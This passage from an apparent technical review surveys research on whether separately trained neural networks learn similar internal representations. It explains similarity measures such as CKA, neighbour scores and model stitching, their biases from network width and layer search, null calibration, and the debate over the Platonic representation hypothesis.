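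*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how such differences arise in a two-layer network trained on every pair of elements in a group. A group has a rule for combining its elements that can be undone, as in modular addition or shuffling cards. Every finite group also has a set of irreducible representations, basic building blocks that play the role of frequencies. The paper proves that each neuron almost surely settles on one irreducible representation (along with its mirror image). When the order of combination doesn't matter, as in addition, this is whichever representation was dominant at the neuron's random start, and every representation except the trivial one is equally likely to be dominant. A very wide network would therefore learn all of these, while two narrow networks would learn different selections.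 This agrees with the experiments by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda described earlier.

For groups in which order matters, researchers again disagreed about what the networks had learned. One account described the algorithm using irreducible representations, and another using cosets, which generalise sets of numbers with the same remainder. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports structure in the weights that both had overlooked, and argues that neither explanation fully accounts for the networks' behaviour. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes the two accounts as now unified. Even in a task this simple, some apparent differences between networks may therefore come from how researchers describe them.

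### The same picture from different networks

Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley found a sharper contrast in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They studied small networks that take a pixel's position and output its colour, so each network draws one picture. An experimenter can also display any hidden neuron's response as a picture. Some networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and the software randomly changed the underlying networks to produce the next generation. The researchers then used SGD to train other networks to draw the same images.

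In the Picbreeder network that generates an image of a skull, hidden neurons show symmetrical, recognisable parts of the skull, and changing a single weight can open or close its mouth. The SGD network outputs almost exactly the same image, but its neurons show irregular patches, and changing a weight distorts the skull in ways that have little to do with its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's structure a fractured entangled representation, because the network stores one regularity in several disconnected pieces and mixes unrelated regularities together.

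The networks' outputs matched for every input, but their internals did not match, even in an informal sense. This doesn't contradict the theorem about softmax networks, which requires more outputs than the representation has dimensions, because these networks output only three numbers per pixel. Picbreeder networks grew gradually, passed through many other images on the way, and depended on people's tastes, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause of the difference in internals.

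The data also differ from those in the experiment with five hidden processes, where SGD did find separate representations and the training data included each process varying while the others stayed the same. A single picture of a skull with its mouth closed contains no evidence that the mouth can move on its own. Varied data may therefore matter more than the training algorithm, but neither experiment tested this directly.

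A network's training history can also matter with richer data. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports an experiment on 20 pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair had different training histories, then received up to 10,000 further updates of the same training. In 16 pairs, the two networks reached matching accuracy, but their representations still differed measurably. Their behaviour was not identical either, since they disagreed on about 3% of individual examples.

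### Predicting the effects of actions

A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will change after an action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested whether learning to predict in this way makes different networks' representations more similar. They kept four existing image networks fixed. DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE are vision transformers trained in different ways, and ResNet is an older convolutional network. On top of each, they trained a six-layer predictor in five simulated environments, including two navigation tasks and a rope-manipulation task.

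The measure of similarity was the average share of an input's nearest neighbours that two predictors' representations have in common. Over ten passes through the training data, the predictors built on SigLIP and MAE became more similar to one built on DINOv2 in most environments. After one pass, predictors were usually less similar to each other than their image networks were, but their similarity had often risen by the tenth. The predictors generally did not become more like their own image networks, so the increase was not simply inherited from those networks. With longer training, similarity sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes levelled off.

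The ResNet predictor stayed dissimilar, which Li and colleagues attribute to its architecture. But it also planned poorly, succeeding 26% and 30% of the time in two of the environments where the DINOv2 predictor reached 90%, so it may have differed because it had not learned the environments well.

Li and colleagues also tested whether one predictor could use another's representation. They joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, and trained only small nonlinear networks to convert between them. The table shows how often the combined predictor led to successful plans in the two navigation tasks, PointMaze and Wall.

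| First three layers | Last three layers | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

The PointMaze results suggest that each predictor's early layers contain most of the information the others need. In Wall, combinations that begin with MAE failed almost completely. Li and colleagues suggest that the MAE predictor lacks information needed for planning in Wall. But it succeeded more than half the time on its own, so its early layers must contain enough information for its own later layers. The small converters may have been unable to translate that information, or errors may have built up over several steps of prediction.

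These tests compare predictors only with one another, although the simulator's true state is available. They show partial agreement about neighbours and some one-way translation, but do not establish that the shared part consists of the positions and velocities that govern the simulation. All the predictors also had the same design and learned from the same environments, which would favour agreement.

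### From small tasks to large models

The hidden Markov experiments come closest to identifying sufficient conditions for convergence. Several architectures learned a linearly readable version of the same beliefs when the ideal summary of the past was small and the networks had ample room for it and learned to predict almost as well as possible. The skull networks and the clock and pizza dispute both show that networks can produce correct outputs without learning matching features.

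It is unclear how far large language models meet the same conditions. Shai and colleagues' first experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, while language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000. A complete belief about the causes of ordinary text would have far more dimensions than any network's activations, so a language model has to compress it, and two models could discard different parts. In the later paper, Shai and colleagues argue that this shortage of dimensions puts large models under extreme pressure to represent separate causes separately, which would make them more alike. That is plausible, but it depends on the causes of text being separate enough for different models to divide them in the same way.

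*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tested whether pretrained language models form beliefs about the hidden state that generates their data. When the hidden state changed slowly and each token was an unreliable clue to it, the models used beliefs about the state to make predictions. When the latest token almost revealed the state, a rule using only that token was nearly optimal, and the models relied on different representations. A language model may therefore use a latent variable only where simpler clues are inadequate, even if that variable generated the data. Nobody can calculate the ideal beliefs for ordinary text, so researchers mostly compare large models with each other instead.

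## How representations are compared, and how the measures mislead

Researchers usually compare two large networks by giving both the same inputs, recording a representation from each, and computing a single score for how similar the representations are. Every score ignores some differences between representations and counts others, so the same two networks can be similar by one score and dissimilar by another.

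For example, suppose Alice's and Bob's networks each represent a photograph by two numbers:

| Photograph | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Cat by day | (−1, −3) | (−3, −1) |
| Dog by day | (1, −3) | (3, −1) |
| Cat at night | (−1, 3) | (−3, 1) |
| Dog at night | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |

In both networks, the first number depends on the animal and the second on the time of day. But Alice's network puts day and night far apart, while Bob's puts cats and dogs far apart. Multiplying Alice's first number by 3 and dividing her second by 3 gives Bob's representation exactly.

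### Measures that ignore linear maps

Let $X$ be a table of Alice's activations, with a row for each of $n$ inputs and a column for each neuron, and let $Y$ be the same for Bob. Subtract the average from every column, so that each has a mean of zero. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of Alice's neurons and the weighted sum of Bob's that are most closely correlated:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,v}\, \operatorname{corr}(Xw, Yv)$$

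CCA then finds further pairs of weighted sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The usual score is the average of all these correlations, the mean canonical correlation used in the experiments on softmax networks. Applying an invertible linear map to either representation doesn't change the score, because a different choice of weights can undo the map. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) argues that this invariance suits neural networks, since the next layer typically applies a linear map and a shift to a representation before using it.

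Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, showed that this tolerance makes such measures useless for wide layers. With 1,000 photographs and 1,000 neurons, a linear map can usually move Alice's 1,000 points to any other 1,000 positions. Any measure that ignores linear maps must then give random noise the same score as a network that matches hers. A common remedy, SVCCA, discards the directions in which the activations vary least before making the comparison.

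Kornblith and colleagues also argued that the scale of each direction matters, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. They therefore wanted a measure that ignores rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, but not other linear maps.

### Measures that compare pairs of inputs

Their choice was centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, one makes an $n \times n$ table of the inner products between every two inputs' representations, which are large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors. A shortcut gives the same number from the activations:

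$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For the four photographs, $X^\top X$ has 4 and 36 on its diagonal, $Y^\top Y$ has 36 and 4, and $X^\top Y$ has 12 and 12. All the other entries are zero, so CKA is $288/1312 \approx 0.22$. A variant replaces the inner products with a bell-shaped (RBF) function of distance, whose width determines how much nearby pairs dominate.

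CKA can change even when a network's information does not. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists duplicated features as one cause. If Alice's network had nine copies of its first neuron, CKA between the old and new versions would be 0.78. Extreme inputs can also dominate the score. If both networks represented a fifth photograph, a blank white one, as (40, 0), CKA between Alice's network and Bob's would rise from 0.22 to 0.99, even though their representations of the other four photographs would differ as much as before.

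Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, builds a table for each network of how differently it represents each pair of inputs, then compares the two tables, usually by rank correlation. The choice of dissimilarity measure determines which changes to a representation affect the score. Rotating a representation has no effect under Euclidean distance, but it can change the score under the correlation-based measure that RSA's inventors used, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*.

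Procrustes distance measures how well one set of points fits over the other after the best rotation or reflection $Q$. If we first scale each table so that its squared entries add up to one, the squared distance is

$$\min_Q \lVert XQ - Y\rVert_F^2 = 2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values. It runs from 0 for a perfect fit to 2.

### Measures that compare neighbours

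The neighbour score that Li and colleagues used to compare world models is the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score (mKNN). If $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in the two networks, then

$$\text{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

In Alice's network, the nearest neighbour of the cat by day is the dog by day, but in Bob's it is the cat at night. The nearest neighbours of the other three photographs also differ between the networks, so the score for $k = 1$ is 0. For $k = 2$ it is 1, because each photograph's two closest neighbours are the same in both networks. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that the score must approach 1 as $k$ approaches the size of the set. A neighbour score therefore means little unless the researchers report $k$ and the number of inputs.

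*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) uses a triplet score that doesn't require choosing $k$. The score is the probability that two networks agree on which of two random inputs is closer to a third. If there are no ties, the triplet score is perfect exactly when the neighbour score is perfect for every $k$ up to $n-2$. Because the triplet score depends only on the order of distances, a few extreme inputs can't change it much.

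Two networks can put the distances between inputs in the same order and still have a low CKA. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Plato to Aristotle* that stretching or squeezing the distances without changing their order leaves every neighbour list intact but can bring CKA close to zero. Suppose Alice's network places 101 inputs unevenly along a line, and Bob's places them almost equally far from one another, with tiny differences that preserve the order of Alice's distances. The neighbour score is then 1 for every $k$, but CKA is about $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$.

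*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between which inputs are related and how far apart they are. To compare relations across a whole dataset, the paper connects all the inputs in each network by the tree with the shortest total length. It then counts the links that the two trees share. But Shi and colleagues point out that such a tree links every input to its nearest neighbour, so this score partly repeats mKNN with $k = 1$. Another hybrid, CKNNA, restricts CKA to pairs of inputs that are close neighbours.

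### Model stitching

Model stitching is the method that Li and colleagues used to combine halves of different world-model predictors. An experimenter freezes both networks and trains only a simple connecting layer $s$ between them. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) writes the goal as

$$\min_s\, \mathcal{L}\big(B_{>\ell}\circ s\circ A_{\le \ell}\big)$$

where $A_{\le\ell}$ is Alice's network up to layer $\ell$, $B_{>\ell}$ is the rest of Bob's, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the task. A low loss means that Alice's layer contains what Bob's later layers need, in a form that $s$ can convert. The test is one-way, and it ignores any information that Bob's later layers don't use.

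Because the connection is trained, stitching can also succeed without showing that two networks learned similar features. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) stitched features learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, into the upper layers of a randomly initialised face-classification network, which had learned nothing for those features to match. Accuracy fell by only 3% in relative terms, although the task was easy to score well on, since always giving the most common answer would have reached about 88% on the same relative scale.

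The table shows how the measures score the four photographs.

| Measure | Score for Alice and Bob | Changes that don't affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1 | Any invertible linear map; shifts |
| CKA | 0.22 | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling; shifts |
| RSA with ordinary distance and rank correlation | 0.50 | The same, and any change that keeps the order of all distances |
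| Squared Procrustes distance, after centring and scaling | 0.8 (0 is a perfect match) | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling; shifts |
| mKNN, $k=1$ | 0 | Any change that keeps each input's nearest neighbour |
| mKNN, $k=2$ | 1 | Any change that keeps each input's two nearest neighbours |
| Triplet score | 0.67 | Any change that keeps the order of distances from each input |
| Linear stitching | No loss of accuracy | Any change that a linear layer can reverse or that later layers ignore |

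These differences affect which theorems a score can test. A low CKA or neighbour score would not contradict the theorem about softmax networks, which guarantees only a linear map between the networks' representations. The match that Ziyin and Chuang predict for deep linear networks would give a perfect score on every measure here. None of the scores shows that a particular concept, such as "night", is present in both networks.

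### Why wide networks seem alike

Two unrelated networks often get a similarity score far from zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) attributes this to the width and depth of the networks.

The effect of width comes from chance correlations. Suppose that Alice's $d_x$ neurons and Bob's $d_y$ neurons all vary independently, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The cross-covariance matrix

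$$C = \frac{X^\top Y}{n-1}$$

has one entry for every pair of neurons. The true covariance of each pair is zero, but the value measured on $n$ inputs is not. If we hold one of Bob's columns fixed, an entry is a sum of independent terms with a variance of $\sum_i y_i^2/(n-1)^2$. The squares in Bob's column add up to $n-1$ on average, so the expected square of the entry is $1/(n-1)$. There are $d_x d_y$ entries, and therefore

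$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert_F^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

This is the average numerator of CKA. For two networks of equal width $d$ with Gaussian activations, the same kind of calculation gives an average of $d(n+d)/(n-1)$ for the denominator. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,025 inputs, two unrelated representations have a CKA of about 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and about 0.8 at 4,096. An experimenter would need nearly 78,000 inputs to bring the CKA at the larger width down to 0.05. A larger model could appear to agree more with other models just because it is wider.

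Activations in real networks are correlated, which reduces the problem. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average CKA over all ways of shuffling which inputs are paired:

$$\frac{\sqrt{r_A r_B}}{n-1}, \qquad r = \frac{(\sum_j \lambda_j)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances along a representation's principal directions. If the variance is spread evenly over 50 directions, $r$ is 50, however many neurons there are. Two such representations have a chance CKA of about 0.05 with 1,025 inputs. The effective dimension therefore matters more than the number of neurons.

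Width also inflates CKA between networks whose representations are partly shared. Gröger and colleagues consider representations in which half of each neuron's variance comes from a signal the two networks share. The true CKA is 0.25, but for a fixed number of inputs the measured value approaches 1 as width grows.

Brain recordings are especially prone to this bias because they contain many measurements of few stimuli. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared two image networks with recordings of people viewing photographs. Shuffling the pairing of brain responses with photographs lowered ordinary CKA only slightly for fMRI scans and not at all for magnetic recordings (MEG). They recommend debiased CKA, which removes the contribution of each input's similarity to itself. Debiased CKA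 was zero for shuffled data and slightly positive for correctly paired fMRI data, but it detected no match in the MEG data.

Neighbour scores avoid the width problem. If the networks are unrelated, each of Bob's $k$ neighbours for an input has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of being among Alice's $k$. This is also the expected score at any width, and it is about 0.01 for $k = 10$ and 1,025 inputs. The triplet score has a chance level of one half for any width and number of inputs.

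### Why deep networks seem alike

Researchers seldom know in advance which layers of two networks should match, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. If the networks have $L_A$ and $L_B$ layers, this takes $M = L_A L_B$ comparisons, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely they are to find a high score by chance.

Suppose that each pair has an average chance score of $\mu$, and that the probability of exceeding it by $t$ is at most $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ describes the size of the random fluctuations. The probability that at least one of the $M$ scores exceeds $\mu$ by $t$ is then at most

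$$M e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$$

This drops below 1 only when $t$ exceeds $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}$. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the expected maximum is at most $\mu$ plus a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$. For two 12-layer networks, $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}$ is about $3.2\sigma$, and for two 48-layer networks, about $3.9\sigma$. The actual increase is usually smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other.

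How much this matters depends on $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the score under shuffling. For debiased CKA with 1,025 inputs, a formula from Shi and colleagues gives a $\sigma$ of about 0.0014, so $3.9\sigma$ is only about 0.005. With 50 inputs, $3.9\sigma$ is about 0.11. With ordinary CKA, chance scores also differ between layers because the layers differ in effective dimension. Searching for the highest score then favours layers with high chance scores, even if they don't match especially well.

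### Null calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by comparing the observed score with scores from deliberately mismatched inputs. This procedure, null calibration, has four steps:

1. Compute the final statistic for the correctly paired inputs. If the researchers plan to report the best score over all pairs of layers, that maximum is the statistic. Call it $T$.
2. Shuffle which of Bob's representations goes with which input, using the same shuffle for all his layers, and recompute the whole statistic, including the search for the best pair of layers. Repeat this at least 200 times with new shuffles.
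3. Sort the observed score together with the shuffled ones and choose a high-ranking value as the threshold $\tau$. For a 5% error rate and 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of the 201 scores, counting from the lowest.
4. Rescale the observed score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right)$$

For example, a CKA of 0.85 between two wide networks, with a threshold of 0.80, becomes 0.25 after calibration. A CKA of 0.60 between two narrower networks, with a threshold of 0.50, becomes 0.20. The raw scores differ greatly, but the calibrated ones are close.

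Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result still inflates the score, because the selection happens after the correction. In simulations with independent random representations, calibrating the final statistic instead removed the effects of both width and depth. For single pairs of layers, calibrated CKA also closely matched debiased CKA. Shuffling has the advantage of working for measures with no known formula for the bias.

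Two unrelated representations get a calibrated score above zero at most 5% of the time. This guarantee requires the inputs to be interchangeable. When they aren't, as with frames from the same video, the shuffles must preserve the groups.

A positive calibrated score shows only that there is some relationship between the two networks' representations. Shuffling breaks every link between their responses to an input, including links that have nothing to do with learned concepts. Both networks might place dark photographs near each other simply because the pixels are similar. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) adjusts CKA and RSA for similarities already present in the inputs. The adjusted scores, like the originals, don't change when a representation is rotated or uniformly scaled.

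A shared architecture can have a similar effect. Convolutional networks combine nearby pixels, so two of them may respond alike to some images before training. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero when they passed the same random inputs through two unrelated random networks. But random inputs lack the structure of photographs, and a wide random layer roughly preserves distances between its inputs, so two untrained networks may still score above zero on photographs. Running the same calibration on untrained copies of the networks would show how much of the score comes from the images and the architecture rather than from learning.

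Before calibration, larger models appear more alike on both CKA and the neighbour score. Calibration removes much of the rise in CKA with model size but little of the rise in the neighbour score. Researchers dispute whether this difference comes from the models or from how the procedure treats the best pair of layers.

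## Surveys of trained models: how far representations converge

Researchers were comparing separately trained networks long before the dispute about calibration. In the 2015 comparison of image networks mentioned earlier, Yixuan Li and colleagues named the subject "convergent learning" and found that the networks shared some features but not others. The same year, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi stitched a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on photographs of places and still got good performance. They found that early layers were easier to exchange than late ones. In 2021 Yamini Bansal and colleagues found that networks trained without labels also stitched well to networks trained with them. They discussed an "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all good networks represent the world alike, named after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike.

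### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that this trend has an endpoint. They treat pictures, text and sound as projections of one underlying world, and conjecture that networks learning from any of them are converging on the same statistical model of the events behind the data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. The hypothesis goes further than the Anna Karenina scenario, in which good networks resemble one another but need not resemble the world. It concerns how a network arranges all its inputs, whereas Wentworth's convergence claim is about particular summaries such as "tree".

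Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks with different architectures, training objectives and datasets. They measured how many nearest neighbours each pair of networks shared on a set of photographs, and grouped the networks by how well they performed on visual tasks. The best-performing networks had the representations most similar to one another.

The better-known experiment compares vision networks with language models. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to the vision networks and the captions to the language models, then computed mKNN with $k = 10$. The better a language model predicted web text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision networks, in a roughly linear relationship. Language models closer to the vision network DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. CLIP, a vision network that learned from captioned images, scored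 higher than the others, but its score fell after further training to classify ImageNet photographs.

The highest scores were only about 0.16, so even the best-matched models agreed on fewer than two of a typical picture's ten neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a real difference between the models.

### Three proposed causes

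Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why larger and more general networks should become more alike:

- Many tasks: fewer representations work well for a hundred tasks than for ten, so each new task or kind of data leaves less room for networks to differ.
- Capacity: if a best representation exists, a large network is more likely to be able to express it, while two small networks may settle for different approximations.
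- Simplicity bias: networks tend to find simple solutions, and if the tendency grows with size, larger networks choose from a smaller set.

All three arguments depend on the best or simplest solution being nearly unique. It may not be, because the theorem about softmax networks shows that even two networks with identical outputs can differ in which inputs are neighbours in their representations.

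To say what the endpoint might be, Huh and colleagues analyse an idealised contrastive learner, which learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur together from pairs drawn at random. With enough capacity, its representation satisfies

$$f(x)\cdot f(y) = \log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)} + C$$

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of $x$ and $y$. For example, if 1% of scenes contain a lighthouse, 10% contain the sea and 0.9% contain both, the two occur together nine times as often as they would by chance, and the logarithm is about 2.2. If every event produces exactly one picture and one caption, pictures occur together as often as their captions do. The ideal vision learner and the ideal language learner then have the same inner products, up to a constant.

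Huh and colleagues note that touch could convey an object's shape but not its colour, so representations learned from different senses may lack the shared information needed to converge completely. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) raise further problems in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. Items may co-occur at different frequencies in different datasets. The formula also requires a representation of at most a few thousand numbers to reproduce a table covering billions of items. This is possible only if the table has a very simple structure, and they know of no evidence that it does. CLIP and similar networks adjust a scaling factor during training, which changes the ideal solution. And it is unclear what the formula implies for language models, which are not contrastive learners.

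### A lattice of claims

The ideal learners would agree on every distance between inputs, but the evidence from real networks is about shared neighbours. Shi and colleagues base their lattice representation hypothesis on this mismatch. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Agreement on all distances is the strongest criterion. It implies agreement on the order of all distances, which implies agreement both on each input's neighbours and on the shortest tree connecting the inputs. Neither of these last two criteria implies the other, so the criteria form a branching lattice rather than a single ranking.

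According to the hypothesis, researchers reach conflicting conclusions about the same models because they apply criteria from different points of the lattice. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly argues that nobody can assess a claim of convergence until its proponents specify what they are comparing and which differences they will ignore. It adds that the answer depends on the inputs, since two networks can agree on one set of inputs and differ on another.

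### Whether overall geometry converges

According to *Back into Plato's Cave*, Huh and colleagues chose the neighbour score (mKNN) after finding only a "very weak trend" with CKA. Gröger and colleagues examined both measures, along with Procrustes distance, before and after null calibration. They used the same 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairs of vision and language models, and took the best score over all pairs of layers. With calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for mKNN it stayed near 0.85.

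A version of CKA that depends mainly on the distances between nearby inputs showed no alignment after calibration. So the models' representations increasingly shared the same neighbours for each input, but not the same distances between those neighbours. Gröger and colleagues proposed replacing the Platonic representation hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, which holds that networks are converging on shared neighbourhoods. Their results with video were similar, although small video networks matched language models poorly however capable the language model was.

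Shi and colleagues dispute the conclusion about CKA. Within each of four families of language models, they measured the rank correlation between a model's size and its CKA with vision networks.

| Language-model family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration can reverse a trend. Suppose a small language model's best CKA is 0.50 and its chance threshold is 0.20, while a larger model has a best score of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.35. Calibration changes these scores to 0.38 and 0.31. When the score is a maximum over pairs of layers, the threshold closely follows the highest chance score of any pair, which may not be the pair that matches best. Calibration can therefore lower the score of a good match because a different pair has a high chance score.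 In Pythia, the best score rose by 0.024 with each doubling in size and the threshold by only 0.006, so the upward trend remained after calibration.

When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families. That undermines the claim that global convergence is an artefact, but it is weak evidence that global convergence is real, because two of the families had only three sizes each, and three models line up in order of size by chance one time in six. In at least one family, even the neighbour trend, measured by mKNN, depends on how researchers treat a few extreme activations. Huh and colleagues clip these activations before scaling every representation to the same length. Without the clipping, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA, and from 0.84 to −0.92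 for mKNN.

### Larger collections of pictures

In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, an input's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* uses the example of a caption about a lighthouse on the Dutch island of Schiermonnikoog. In the small collection, a language model's nearest captions include a beach in Wales and a street in Vienna. In a collection of a million, they include a beach, a map and a tower on the same island. There is no obvious reason why a vision network would represent the lighthouse as more similar to these than to lighthouses elsewhere.

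When the researchers enlarged the collection to a million Wikipedia pictures, and then to 15 million from another source, agreement between DINOv2 and a language model dropped sharply. At a million pictures, the tendency of better language models to agree more with vision models had largely vanished. It also seemed weaker for newer models. On ImageNet, both kinds of model usually found neighbours of the right class but rarely picked the same individual picture. The researchers suspect each model has something like an *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the perceptual world that an animal's senses create.

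Shi and colleagues attribute the drop at least partly to scale. With $k$ fixed at 10, a larger collection restricts the comparison to closer neighbours. In their own test, the median mKNN between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384. When $k$ grew in proportion to the collection, the score stayed roughly stable. With $k$ fixed, though, the score expected by chance falls even faster than the measured score. Fine-grained agreement is therefore small but real, at about 14 times chance with 16,384 pictures, compared with about 2.3 times with 256.

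The score doesn't always drop as the collection grows. Copies of one language model that differed only in their random starting point kept nearly the same score, and pairs of vision networks lost less than vision–language pairs did. Models trained on different modalities, such as images and text, do seem to differ in fine detail. This weakens the Platonic representation hypothesis more than the natural abstraction hypothesis, since two learners can share the concept "lighthouse" without agreeing on which lighthouses are most alike.

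### Relations, distances and attributes

You et al. argue that the contrast between local and global agreement is misleading because mKNN, the local measure, ignores the sizes of distances, while CKA, the global one, doesn't. They separated these two differences in tests on 204 pairs of vision and language models. To measure global agreement, they counted the links shared by the two models' minimum spanning trees. After calibration, every pair scored above chance on both shared tree links and shared neighbours, and both scores generally rose with model size.

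They then made distances count by giving each shared link the weight

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log d_A - \log d_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the link's rescaled lengths in the two models. At $\tau = 0.1$, a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.39, and the average scores fell to 39% of their original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. Some fall is automatic, because the weights can only lower a score. The more informative result is that the rise with model size also flattened as the test became stricter, at both scales. You and colleagues conclude that relations converge both locally and globally, while distances converge much less. They found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and text models.

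The claim about global relations is weaker than it looks. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the tree links shared by a vision model and a language model just join an input to its nearest neighbour. The remaining links, which connect separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all model pairs, but they found no clear evidence that this agreement grows with size.

Shi and colleagues tested whether two models put all the distances in the same order and differ only in how they stretch them. They looked for an increasing function that converts one model's distances into the other's. In the typical pair, the best curve explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight line did. Most of the disagreement is therefore irregular, and a common change of scale does not account for it.

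Bangachev and colleagues offer a different explanation of why neighbours might agree when distances don't. They model a representation as

$$f(x) = A\,\big(z(x)\odot m(x)\big) + \text{noise}$$

where $z(x)$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which attributes an input has, $m(x)$ is the strength the network gives to each attribute, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and the columns of $A$ are the network's directions for the attributes. Only $z(x)$ is the same for every network. Inputs with many attributes in common will then be close together in any good network, but their exact distances depend on that network's strengths and directions.

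To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders on 30 representations of captioned photographs from text, image and multimodal models. Models usually agreed more on which inputs were neighbours when compared by their sparse features than by their original activations, especially between vision and language. MAE, a vision network that matched other models poorly in Huh and colleagues' survey, matched them much better when compared by sparse features. Just subtracting each model's average representation also increased agreement for every pair. These results fit the explanation but don't confirm it. The procedure also discarded features that were active on more than 10% of the inputs, so part of the gain may come from removing broad differences between models, whether or not the remaining features are attributes of the world.

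### Shared training data

The simplest alternative to the Platonic hypothesis is that models resemble one another because people made all their training data. Photographers and writers choose many of the same subjects, and captions describe what people thought worth mentioning. A vision network and a language model can therefore share no training files and still learn from the same human choices about what to record. If this explanation is right, models trained on cosmological surveys or quantum simulations might converge on concepts with no counterpart in everyday photographs.

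*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four language models. Three reliably grouped words from the same topic, which tend to occur in the same texts, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that are spelled very differently. This is easier to explain by shared patterns of co-occurrence than by a shared grasp of meaning, although four models are too few to be sure.

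Convergence also depends on the amount of data. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common English words than about rare ones. Disagreement grew roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is a word's frequency. Statistical error scales the same way, doubling when a word is four times rarer. The pattern held among words of one grammatical type and among words that every model treats as a single token. This suggests that models approach a common target as they see more examples, but the target could be the world or merely the way people write about it.

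Lenc and Vedaldi stitched together networks trained on ImageNet and on photographs of places, showing that models can learn compatible representations without identical datasets. But people took both sets of photographs, and agreement among models trained on human data is weak evidence that a learner with very different data would share their concepts.

### Shared architecture and untrained networks

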